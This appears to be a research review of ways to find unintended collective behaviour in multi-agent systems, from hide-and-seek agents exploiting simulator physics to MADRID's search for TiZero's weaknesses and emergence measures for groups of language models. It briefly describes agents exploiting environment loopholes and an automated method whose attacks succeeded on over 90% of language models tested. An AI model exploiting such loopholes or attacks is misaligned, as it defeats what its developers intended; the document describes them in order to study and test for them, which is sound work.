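Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. In what they call box surfing, a seeker stands on a box, holds on to it and pushes itself along, taking the box with it. This works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed them to do so even when they were not on the ground. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the six strategies.

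Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced OpenAI's list of other gaps the agents found in the simulated physics. Hiders learned to push the ramps out of the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases a hider took a box and ran away with it forever, which was possible only when the researchers had set no penalty for leaving the arena.

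The researchers noticed the strategies by watching games and by keeping simple statistics, such as how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. The statistics helped date changes that someone had already seen, but they would have been poor at detecting a new strategy, because box surfing increased box movement only slightly. Reward was no better, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

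What the agents discovered also depended on how long they trained and how varied the arena was. One training run took 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. At that rate, box surfing would have appeared after about four days, so a run stopped after two days would have missed it. With one agent on each side, no walls and the same starting positions every time, only the first two stages appeared. An engineer who tests a trained team in a simplified arena may therefore see much milder behaviour than the team shows in use.

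Box surfing was unintended, but a single seeker could do it, so it is better described as a loophole in the simulator than as a collective behaviour. A variant of the game produced a clearer case. Three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and, as soon as the other two were clear, fetched a box to close the trap. Baker and colleagues describe this as completely surprising. The strategy needed several agents in different roles, and no one had specified it.

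Training can uncover such behaviour only if it increases the team's reward. The hiders trapped the seekers because that saved the food. If a team had had a harmful habit that did not affect its reward, training would not have reinforced it, and the researchers might never have noticed it.

### A football team and its record

Football is harder for agents to learn because a goal may come only after hundreds of steps and each player has to work with nine others. In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a team for the full 11-against-11 game in Google Research Football, a simulator. A simple script controls the goalkeeper. The ten other players share one neural network, but each acts on its own observations and receives its player number as an input.

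TiZero trained for 45 days, first in easy positions close to the opponents' goal and then against a growing pool of its own earlier versions. In its developers' evaluation, it won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%. It completed about 19 passes per match, compared with seven for the previous best system. This suggests teamwork, although the players earned a small extra reward for passing.

A win rate like this shows that TiZero's weaknesses rarely made it lose a match against those opponents, but not what the weaknesses are or whether a different opponent could exploit them.

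### Filling a map with bad positions

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built MADRID, a tool for finding weaknesses in trained teams. It uses quality-diversity search to collect many different starting positions from which the simulated football team TiZero does badly. Like novelty search, it keeps an archive, but it also scores every entry.

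A position consists of the coordinates of 20 players and the ball. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and files each position under the cell that contains the ball. It keeps a separate grid for each of 51 *reference* teams, which are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's three built-in teams (easy, medium and hard). The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 slots, each holding one position.

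The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Put random positions into some of the slots and score them.
2. Pick a position from the archive and shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Score the new position and find the slot it belongs to.
4. Store it if the slot is empty or if its score beats that of the position already there.
5. Go back to step 2.

Samvelyan and colleagues used a refined version that also learns from earlier improvements which changes to try next.

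The score is *regret*, the gap between the result an agent achieved and the best result known to be possible in the same situation. Regret is high when TiZero fails and a better result was possible. Samvelyan (2024) explains in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that it is low when a position is either hopeless or easy. Counting goals against TiZero would work less well, because the search would fill up with positions in which an opponent stands in front of an open goal and no team could prevent a goal.

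Nobody knows the best possible result in football, so MADRID lets a reference team play the position instead:

regret = V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match. The same position can lead to different results, so MADRID plays it four times and averages them.

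The example below uses the slot where the ball is just outside the opponents' penalty area and the medium built-in team is the reference. The results are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Position | Reference against TiZero | TiZero against TiZero | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the slot | 1, 0, 1, 0 (average 0.5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (average 0) | 0.5 |
| New, after small shifts | 1, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.75) | 0, −1, 0, 0 (average −0.25) | 1.0 |

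The new position replaces the old one. If the shifts had moved the ball across a cell boundary, the new position would have competed for the neighbouring cell's slot instead, so a bad position found in one part of the pitch can lead to others nearby.

Regret reaches its maximum of 2 when the reference team scores every time and TiZero concedes every time. One position in the archive had a regret of 1.75.

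Samvelyan's thesis contains a small example of why it helps to search over positions and opponents together. It lists an agent's regret for each pairing of four environments with three opponents. The environment and the opponent with the highest average regrets give a regret of 0.4 when paired, but another pair gives 0.6. Someone who looked for the hardest environment first and the hardest opponent afterwards would miss that pair.

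### How much better than random positions?

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first tried random positions without keeping an archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference teams in most of them. The second kept the archive but filled it only with new random positions instead of altering old ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind.

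In about 90% of the positions MADRID ended up with, the nominally weaker reference team did better than TiZero. The reference team scored about 70% of the time. These figures are not TiZero's failure rates in ordinary play, because the search chose positions where TiZero did badly and could place players anywhere, including in arrangements that a real match might never produce. Comparing these positions with records of ordinary matches would show which ones matter.

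The recorded regrets are also probably too high, because the estimates are noisy and the archive keeps the highest ones. If TiZero and a reference team would each score from some position half the time, the true regret is zero. With four runs each, the estimated regret would still be at least 0.75 in about one case in 28. The second search has the same bias, so the comparison with it is still fair.

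A more serious limit is that 48 of the 51 reference teams are TiZero's own earlier versions. If they all make the same mistake, none of them does better and the regret against them is zero. The built-in teams partly remedy this, since they were the ones that consistently passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero often failed to do.

Each run of MADRID took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor and ten CPUs. That is long for a test, but shorter than the training, which took 45 days on 800 processors.

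### Weak play or a collective failure?

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret and described eleven kinds of mistake. They can be sorted by how many of TiZero's players seem to be at fault:

| Players at fault | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| One | Shooting into its own goal; shooting from a narrow angle; shooting while sprinting; hesitating before a shot; running up and down to no purpose; ignoring a ball it could have reached first; taking a poor line in defence |
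| A passer and a receiver | Passing to a teammate who is clearly offside; not passing to a teammate in a better position |
| Several defenders | Failing to stop an opponent who runs slowly with the ball |
| The whole team | Running back to defend while the ball is near the opponents' goal, which leaves one attacker alone |

All eleven weaknesses are unintended in the sense that the developers wanted TiZero to win, but most are weak play by one footballer. A test of a single player with the ball could have revealed an own goal, for example.

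The mass retreat is the best candidate for an unintended collective behaviour, because the attacker's trouble comes from what the other players do. But all ten players use the same network, so they may have made the same misjudgement separately. The same doubt applies to the example in which three of TiZero's players let a slow-moving attacker walk past and score. TiZero's players always sprint and try to block an opponent instead of tackling, so what looks like a failure to coordinate could be the same bad habit in each player.

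MADRID cannot show whether a weakness lies in one player or in how the team plays together, because its reference team replaces all ten players at once. An engineer could replay the position and let the reference team control one player at a time. If replacing a single attacker solved the problem, the fault would lie mainly with the original player. If it took replacing several players, the fault would lie in how they play together.

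The regret score also combines weaknesses in attack and defence. When a reference team scores, it may have attacked better than TiZero would have, or TiZero may have defended badly against an unfamiliar style. The narrow-angle shots are an example of weak attack, which calls for better attacking play, while the slow runner is an example of weak defence, which calls for more varied opponents in training.

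Samvelyan and colleagues left repairing the weaknesses to future work. The thesis applies the same kind of archive to language models, organising attacks by type of harm and style of attack. One language model rewrites the prompts and another judges which answer is less safe. More than 90% of the resulting attacks succeeded on every model tested, and training a model on them made it harder to attack. But these tests involved one model at a time, so they could find only the weaknesses of individual models.

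### One strong attacker, or a set to use again

Another way to expose a trained agent's weaknesses is to train a single opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, to beat it. Samvelyan and colleagues mention one that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the leading Go program of the time, by tricking it into serious blunders. Amateur players beat this opponent easily. An adversarial policy is very convincing evidence of a weakness, and it can set up a long deception that no starting position would contain. However, once it can win by exploiting one weakness, its training doesn't reward it for finding another. MADRID fills every slot separately, so one severe mistake cannot displace the rest, and an engineer can see whether the weaknesses are confined to one part of the pitch.

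A trained attacker may also be useless once the developers update the system it was trained to beat. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) therefore used their method, ARTS, to train attackers that testers could reuse on other teams. These *antagonists* respond to what they observe, unlike the evolved tester agents that follow a fixed list of actions.

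ARTS trains one antagonist for every member of a team. In each training episode, it replaces a random selection of the team with the corresponding antagonists, whose reward is the negative of the team's. A team of eight needs 16 networks, eight ordinary and eight hostile, instead of a separate set of attackers for every combination of members that might fail. The ordinary agents cannot tell which teammates have been replaced. For a test, the engineer stops the training and puts the antagonists into a different team.

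Phan and colleagues tried this in a simulated factory with a 5-by-5 grid of machines. Four or eight agents each had to visit machines for four tasks and then reach an exit within 50 steps. With the best antagonists, an average of 67% of the remaining ordinary agents failed to finish in the four-agent tests and 71% in the eight-agent tests, across teams trained in different ways. Antagonists that moved at random were less effective, and stopped more than half of the ordinary agents only in the eight-agent tests.

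The comparison is biased in the antagonists' favour, because the random agents replaced half of the team while the strongest antagonists replaced at least three quarters of it. The average for eight agents also included a team in which no agent had ever completed its tasks in training, even without saboteurs. Its failures counted as flaws detected by the test.

The antagonists mostly worked by getting in the other agents' way. Teams that trained against them learned to keep clear of everyone and became harder to stop. But in the tests with eight agents, this training also made them finish less often when they worked with ordinary, cooperative agents. Repeating the sabotage test would not reveal this problem.

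A blocked conveyor belt in such a test is a failure of resilience when part of the team turns hostile. It is little evidence of what the agents would do together when all of them work. Phan and colleagues intend the antagonists to represent broken hardware and faulty software as well as attacks, but a broken machine does not usually pursue other machines. They also state that ARTS cannot verify a system, since a team that passes may still be faulty.

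All their tests took place in the same factory, so the results support reuse across teams but not across settings. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, report wider reuse for testing machines such as self-driving cars. They train agents to act as hostile pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, within limits meant to keep their behaviour reasonable, and report that these agents also work against vehicles and in environments not used in training.

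### A robot arm and the person steering it

The clearest collective failures came from the smallest group, one robot and one person. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot guesses which bottle the person wants and helps by moving towards it.

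One axis of their archive was the distance between the bottles, and the other was how far the person strayed from a straight path. The score was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, up to ten seconds. The person was also simulated. The program placed five points along the straight line to the bottle, moved each sideways by up to five centimetres and steered the simulated person from one to the next.

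After 10,000 simulated attempts, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the archive. Random sampling had filled 48%, and an optimiser that looked only for the worst result had filled 39%. Random sampling did poorly partly because it almost never produced a very accurate user, which requires all five points to be close to the line. The chance that all five are within one centimetre of it is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000.

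The most interesting failures involved such users. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the person wanted the far one, the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two behaviours that are sensible separately but caused the failure together. The program's cost function favoured nearby bottles, so it overestimated the chance that the near one was the goal. The simulated person, meanwhile, pushed the joystick more gently when the next point was close, and the robot's pull towards the wrong bottle cancelled out the push. When the researchers removed the part of the cost function responsible, the robot reached the right bottle. A real person could also have freed the robot by pushing harder, but would have had to work against the robot to do so.

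They then tested a simpler method, which blends the person's command with the robot's. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the person steers ten centimetres to the left of it while the robot steers ten centimetres to the right. Both paths are safe, but an equal blend runs into the obstacle. This fits Altmann and colleagues' definition of an emergent failure almost exactly, because each partner does its own job correctly and the pair still crashes. The search found such collisions, which earlier theoretical work had predicted, whereas the bottle failure surprised the researchers. They reproduced some of the scenarios on a real robot arm with a joystick.

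Neither axis of the archive described whether the bottles were in line. The failure stood out anyway, because it appeared in a part of the map where the person was steering almost perfectly and the robot should have had no trouble. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding the bottles' alignment as an axis in a further search, to find out how closely aligned they must be for the robot to get stuck.

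## Measuring whether a group of language models acts as more than its parts

MADRID could not show whether TiZero's mass retreat came from ten players making the same mistake separately or from how they played together. Some researchers try to answer this kind of question by calculating how much better they can predict a group's future from the state of the whole group than from the state of each member separately. The calculation needs only a recording of the group, not a list of failures to look for, so in principle it could reveal coordination that no tester had anticipated.

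### Information that no single agent carries

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X and Y are coin tosses that always match, I(X; Y) is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

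Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and Y is the *parity* of the number of heads, meaning whether it is even or odd. One agent's result carries no information about Y, because the other toss is equally likely to make the number even or odd. Both results together determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of information about Y. That bit is *synergy*, information that several agents carry jointly but none carries alone.

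Most real cases are mixtures. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two agents carry about Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information that both agents carry individually, and unique information is what only one of them carries. A researcher can measure the information from the first agent, from the second, and from both together. These three measurements can't determine four unknowns (redundancy, synergy and each agent's unique information), so the researcher has to add a definition. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts.

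The choice of definition changes the measured synergy. Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it, and each approves at random half the time. Their decisions together carry 0.81 bits of information about the payment, and either decision alone carries 0.31. Under the common definition, the synergy is 0.5 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies another definition to the same logical problem and gets 0.31 bits. That definition counts only the information about the payment available from a signal that reveals neither agent's decision, such as whether the two agents agreed.

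### Predicting the group from the group

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a test that avoids this choice. The tester picks a group-level quantity V that depends only on the states of the parts, X₁ to Xₙ. For a flock of birds, V might be the position of its centre. The score is the information that V carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each part carries about that future:

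Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)]

Suppose four agents each hold a random bit, and V is the parity of the four bits. If they hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, the number of ones is odd, and at the next step the group moves at random to one of the eight combinations with an odd number of ones. The parity never changes, so knowing it gives 1 bit of information about the next parity. Knowing any single agent's bit gives none, because the other three are equally likely to make the total odd or even. The score is 1 − (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 1 bit. If the parity stayed the same in only 90% of steps, the score would be 0.53 bits.

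A positive score is enough to show synergy. With two parts, V cannot carry more information about the future than the parts do together, and that total is redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy. The test subtracts what each part carries alone, which removes each unique term once and the redundancy twice. The score is therefore at most synergy minus redundancy, so it can be positive only if there is some synergy.

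A negative score is inconclusive because redundancy may outweigh any synergy. If ten robots all carry the same bit about the group's next move, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. If the group also carried a second bit that was pure synergy, the score would rise only to 2 − 10 = −8.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, ran into this problem with real fish. In the recordings they used, ten fish visibly schooled in a shallow tank, but the average score over six groups was −0.01 because information shared by all ten fish had been subtracted ten times instead of once. Adding back the surplus raised the score to 0.98. The same correction raised the score of a simulated flock circling in a rigid formation from −1.39 to 0.66. With the full correction, this rigid flock scored higher than a more flexible one that had come first on the original test,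 so the score is a poor way to rank groups by how coordinated they are.

A positive score also doesn't mean that the agents respond to one another. Suppose three agents each guess "high" or "low", and after every round they are all told the majority guess. In the next round, each agent independently guesses the opposite of that majority 60% of the time. If V is the majority guess, the score is about 0.01 bits, all of which comes from the shared announcement.

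### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these ideas to groups of language models playing a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many are playing. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low.

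Agents do worse in this game if they behave identically. Ten agents that always guess the same number can only reach totals that are multiples of ten, so with a target of 247 they would keep swinging between 240 and 250. They can win only if some guess higher than others, for example seven guessing 25 and three guessing 24.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in groups of 3 to 15. Each extra member lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. The main experiment used groups of ten, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

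- **Control:** the agents received the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who loves classical music.
- **Persona and thinking about others:** the agents also had to think about what other agents might do and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, using 100 groups per condition for each model.

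Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess and recorded only whether the result was relatively high or low. He did the same with the group's total error, which he used as V. He then calculated *time-delayed mutual information*, which measures how much information one round gives about the next.

One test was Rosas and colleagues' score. A second applied partial information decomposition to every pair of agents. It measured the information about the pair's next guesses that their current guesses provided together but neither provided alone. The group's result was the median over all 45 pairs. A third test measured how much information three agents together provided about the group's next error, and whether this was more than the most informative two of them provided.

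Short records produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each result with the same calculation on shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept the group's total but destroyed any individual roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which broke up patterns lasting longer than a block.

### Weak signals in single groups

The table shows the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

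| Test | Control | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Rosas score above zero, all groups pooled (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Information in groups of three above zero, pooled (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that groups of language models can show emergence, and that prompts can steer it. On the third test, the guesses of agents prompted to think about others gave much more information about where the group was heading than other agents' guesses did. But three of these agents gave no more information than the best two, so the result mainly reflected alignment between agents rather than a more complex kind of synergy. A separate statistical test found that lasting differences between agents were more common in groups with personas, and most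 common when those agents also had to think about others. This last result is unsurprising, because the prompt had asked those agents to complement one another.

The pooled results are strong, but a tester usually has to judge a single system. By the Rosas score, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The pairwise test was significant for more groups, but still fewer than half.

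The pairwise test also depended heavily on what Riedl treated as ordinary behaviour. As a check, he sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and tried two baselines. One removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, and the other removed what simple agents would do if they followed the midpoint strategy and ignored everyone else. The table gives the p-values for synergy between pairs.

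| Behaviour removed first | Control | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| Simple midpoint strategy | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

The verdict reversed for every condition. Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and more relevant because it removes coordination that comes only from the shared feedback. That is a good reason to prefer it here, but this baseline was possible only because the game has an obvious simple strategy to compare with. Nobody knows what ordinary uncoordinated behaviour would look like for agents writing software or negotiating contracts.

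Higher scores did not mean better play. The share of groups that won did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted winning, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's explanation is that a group's members need to work toward the same goal and also contribute different things. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from one game and because winning groups stop early, which leaves shorter records.

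Of the other four models, the smaller Llama model won at most 14% of its games, mostly because its groups kept swinging between too high and too low. The remaining three won between 51% and 75%, depending on the condition. They showed synergy on at least some tests, but not consistently across conditions.

### Earlier searches for emergence in simulations

Researchers were trying to detect emergence automatically long before language models. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, review three families of methods, which differ mainly in how much the researcher must know beforehand.

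The most ambitious method, which Kubik proposed in 2003, needs no prior knowledge of the behaviour. It lists every state that the whole system reaches, then every state that could result from combining the behaviour of agents acting alone. Any state that appears only on the first list counts as emergent. The second list grows so fast with the number of agents that Szabo and colleagues could handle at most ten simulated birds, which already produced more than ten million combinations.

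In a second family of methods, an expert describes the emergent event and a program searches the records for its causes. A third family tracks a variable that an expert has chosen, such as the centre of a flock. The Rosas score belongs to this third family because someone has to choose the variable V.

Szabo and colleagues proposed skipping Kubik's second list and keeping only the states in which agents interact a lot. They measured interaction either by how close each bird was to its nearest neighbour or by how many birds were reacting to others. This let them analyse 4,096 birds, but the two measures disagreed. Of 4,868 candidate states, 442 fell in the highest band of interaction by the first measure and 2,583 by the second. They did not determine how many of the flagged states were truly emergent or how many emergent states the measures missed. The measures also assume that agents interact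 directly, so they would not suit Riedl's players, who influence one another only through the group's total.

Another of their methods drew a graph of which birds had interacted and compared it with a graph from a flock of 20. It detected flocking in groups of 16 and of 50 to 100 birds. This could help a tester recognise a problem in a new system, but only if someone has seen the problem before.

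The methods in the review detected flocking, traffic jams and "gliders" (small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a well-known simulation), all of which researchers already knew about. Rosas and colleagues also tested their score on the Game of Life and simulated flocks, as well as on brain recordings from monkeys reaching for things. Newer work often starts with familiar examples too. *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain* (2025) tests its measure on a toy model of randomly moving agents with four known types of behaviour. Familiar examples are a sensible first test, but they can't show whether a measure would find something new.

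### What a tester could do with the score

A high score does not show whether the coordination is harmful. As *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out, emergent behaviour can be beneficial or detrimental, and flexible joint problem-solving is a main reason for using several agents. A rescue team that divides up the work well could get the same score as a group of sellers that divides up the market, so someone would still have to look at what the agents were doing.

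A more serious problem is that a group can fail badly without synergy, as the two programs that pushed up the price of the fly book did. Each seller's price was a fixed multiple of the other's, so at the end of a daily round either price was enough to predict the next day's average. Because the two prices carried the same information, the Rosas score is negative if V is the average price. This would not count as emergence under the definition that Riedl and Rosas recommend, which requires synergy, even though the price rise came entirely from the interaction between the programs.

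Groups of language models may often fail by behaving redundantly. Riedl and Rosas note that identical copies can only provide redundant information, and many deployed groups consist of copies of one model. If all the copies sell the same share at once or accept the same false claim, their behaviour is highly redundant. A tester should therefore measure redundancy as well as synergy, and will need a separate test of whether each member would have reached the group's conclusion alone.

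Text is also hard to turn into numbers. Riedl's agents produced whole numbers, but most language-model agents produce messages, code and tool calls. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that information theory could provide a common language for studying groups of such agents, but they list this conversion as one of the obstacles. A researcher might use the words themselves, the model's probabilities for each word, or *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The tester has to guess in advance which features matter, as when choosing a behaviour vector for novelty search. For example, the prices two sales agents offered might reveal that they were colluding, but the politeness of their messages probably would not.

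A full decomposition also needs a lot of data, and its number of terms grows so quickly that it becomes impractical with six or more agents. Riedl's pairwise test avoids this problem, but it would miss synergy that only appears among three or more agents. For example, if three agents each hold a random bit and only the parity of all three matters, no pair of bits gives any information about that parity.

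Analysing even a pair of agents requires a long record. With two levels per guess, two agents have four possible joint states in each round, which makes 16 combinations across two consecutive rounds, and with three levels there are 81. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions, so most of the 81 combinations would never occur. Such sparse data tend to inflate estimates of mutual information and synergy. Riedl used several corrections, but when he limited the Rosas test to the first ten rounds, only the agents that had to think about others still showed a significant effect. Agents that work together for weeks would leave much longer records, but pooling the data would be risky because their behaviour might change over that time.

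The measures may be more useful for comparing a system with its own past. The military testing paper suggests that a measured change in how a group of agents interacts could be a reason to reconsider the system's approval. A tester could fix the encoding and the baseline, record the score over many runs, and investigate any shift after a model update. The tester would not need to know what score is normal for groups in general. False alarms could be common, since a harmless change in the number of agents or the length of their tasks can also change the score.

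None of these studies reports a measure that detected an unintended behaviour observers had missed. Observers could see the fish schooling, but the original score failed to detect it, so the researchers corrected the score.

Riedl did find an unexpected failure among the language models, but by reading their reasoning rather than from the synergy scores. When the feedback seemed to contradict the midpoint strategy, Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning. For example, an agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, and then reread the instructions repeatedly because there is no whole number in between. The feedback made sense only if the other agents had changed their guesses too. Some agents recognised this but still could not settle on a number. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt that told an agent to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

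## Forecasting a crowd from tests of one agent

Groups of language models can settle on shared habits that nobody gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Two agents, picked at random from a group of 24, each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five games, and its prompt doesn't mention a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15.

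Groups settled on some letters more often than others, which Ashery and colleagues call *collective bias*. This happened even with agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed no significant preference on their first move, when their memory was empty. A tester who checked only that move would have missed the bias.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the same three researchers answer that the models, when asked, assumed they were playing a single opponent. The models also recommended sticking with the first letter that worked, which would have made it harder for a group to agree. The objection matters less to a tester than to a social scientist, because the group agrees either way. But if the models did recognise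 the game, they might behave differently in an unfamiliar task.

The bias comes from later moves. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reduced the game to two words, so each remembered game has four possible records (the agent's word and its partner's). A memory of up to five games can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, they recorded the model's probability of choosing each word. They could then simulate a group of any size by drawing from these probabilities, without running the model again, and the results closely matched real runs.

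The collective bias therefore appears in how an agent responds to experience, not in its first choice, and a tester can measure those responses in one agent. Unlike the information measures, this approach does not require recording the group. Like parameterised verification, it can cover groups of any size, but it gives an estimate rather than a proof.

Small groups were a poor guide to large ones. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes and in every run at the largest. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

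### How a slightly steeper response changes the outcome

Suppose a large crowd chooses between options A and B, and everyone chooses again each round after seeing the last result. Each agent picks A with a probability of 50% plus 0.9 times the amount by which A's previous share exceeded 50%. If 60% of the crowd starts with A, that share falls to 59%, then 58.1%, and reaches about 51% after 20 rounds. An even split is stable because the crowd returns to it after any disturbance.

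With 1.1 in place of 0.9, the next shares are 61% and 62.1%, and the lead keeps growing. After 16 rounds 96% choose A, and one round later everyone does. In the first round, the two kinds of agent differ by only two percentage points. Measuring a probability of 60% to within one point takes about 9,200 queries, so a tester could easily mistake one kind for the other.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured such responses in ten models. A journal published the work in 2026. Their groups had up to 1,000 agents, and each agent in turn saw a list of everyone else's choices between two meaningless letters and then chose one. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first letter roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

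P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first letter minus the share supporting the second. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, is the steepness of the curve at an even split, like 0.9 and 1.1 in the example. The crowd stops changing when m = tanh(βm). The S-shaped curve flattens towards its ends, so a β just above 1 leaves a sizeable minority:

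| β | Where a very large crowd settles |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% to 50% |
| 1.1 | 75% to 25% |
| 1.5 | 93% to 7% |
| 2.0 | 98% to 2% |

Full agreement is harder to reach in a bigger group. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 1.8% if β is 2. At that rate, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and a group of 1,000 has about 18. To keep the expected number below one, β must exceed half the natural logarithm of the group's size. For most models, β also fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They ran the largest GPT-4 Turbo group only once, so the estimate for that model is rough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents.

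In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo warns that conformity alone could lead individually aligned agents into a misaligned collective state. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because the agents chose between two letters, neither better than the other. The curve depended on the options being meaningless. When the researchers offered "yes" and "no" instead, the models were so biased towards "yes" that the formula no longer fitted.

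### Predicting which posts will spread

Every agent in those groups saw every other agent. On a social network, an agent sees only the accounts it follows, and some agents follow many more than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether measurements of one agent could predict how far a post would spread through such a network.

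The agents ran mistral:7b, a small model with public weights. The prompt gave an agent one of four political posts, the number of accounts it followed (k), and how many of those accounts supported the post (m). The agent then decided whether to reshare it. Some agents shared the post at the start. An agent decided again, with no memory of its earlier decisions, whenever another account it followed shared the post. It could not take back a share.

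The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts, up to 155, and the number who had shared the post. This took about two million queries per post. The answers depended on both numbers, not just their ratio. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When 1 of 3 had shared, the agent shared a post supporting gun ownership 82% of the time and each of the others at most 23% of the time.

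The forecast first combines an agent's repeated decisions. If it shares with a probability of 20% after one contact has shared and 50% after a second, the chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The researchers then used an existing theory of cascades on networks. Let q be the chance that a link leads to an agent that ends up sharing, and ρ the fraction that shares at the start. Then

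q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × A(q)

where A(q) is the average chance that an agent at the end of a link shares, if each of its other contacts shares with probability q. Well-connected agents count for more in this average because more links lead to them. A program starts with q = 0 and recalculates until q stops changing, which gives the final size of the cascade. The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another.

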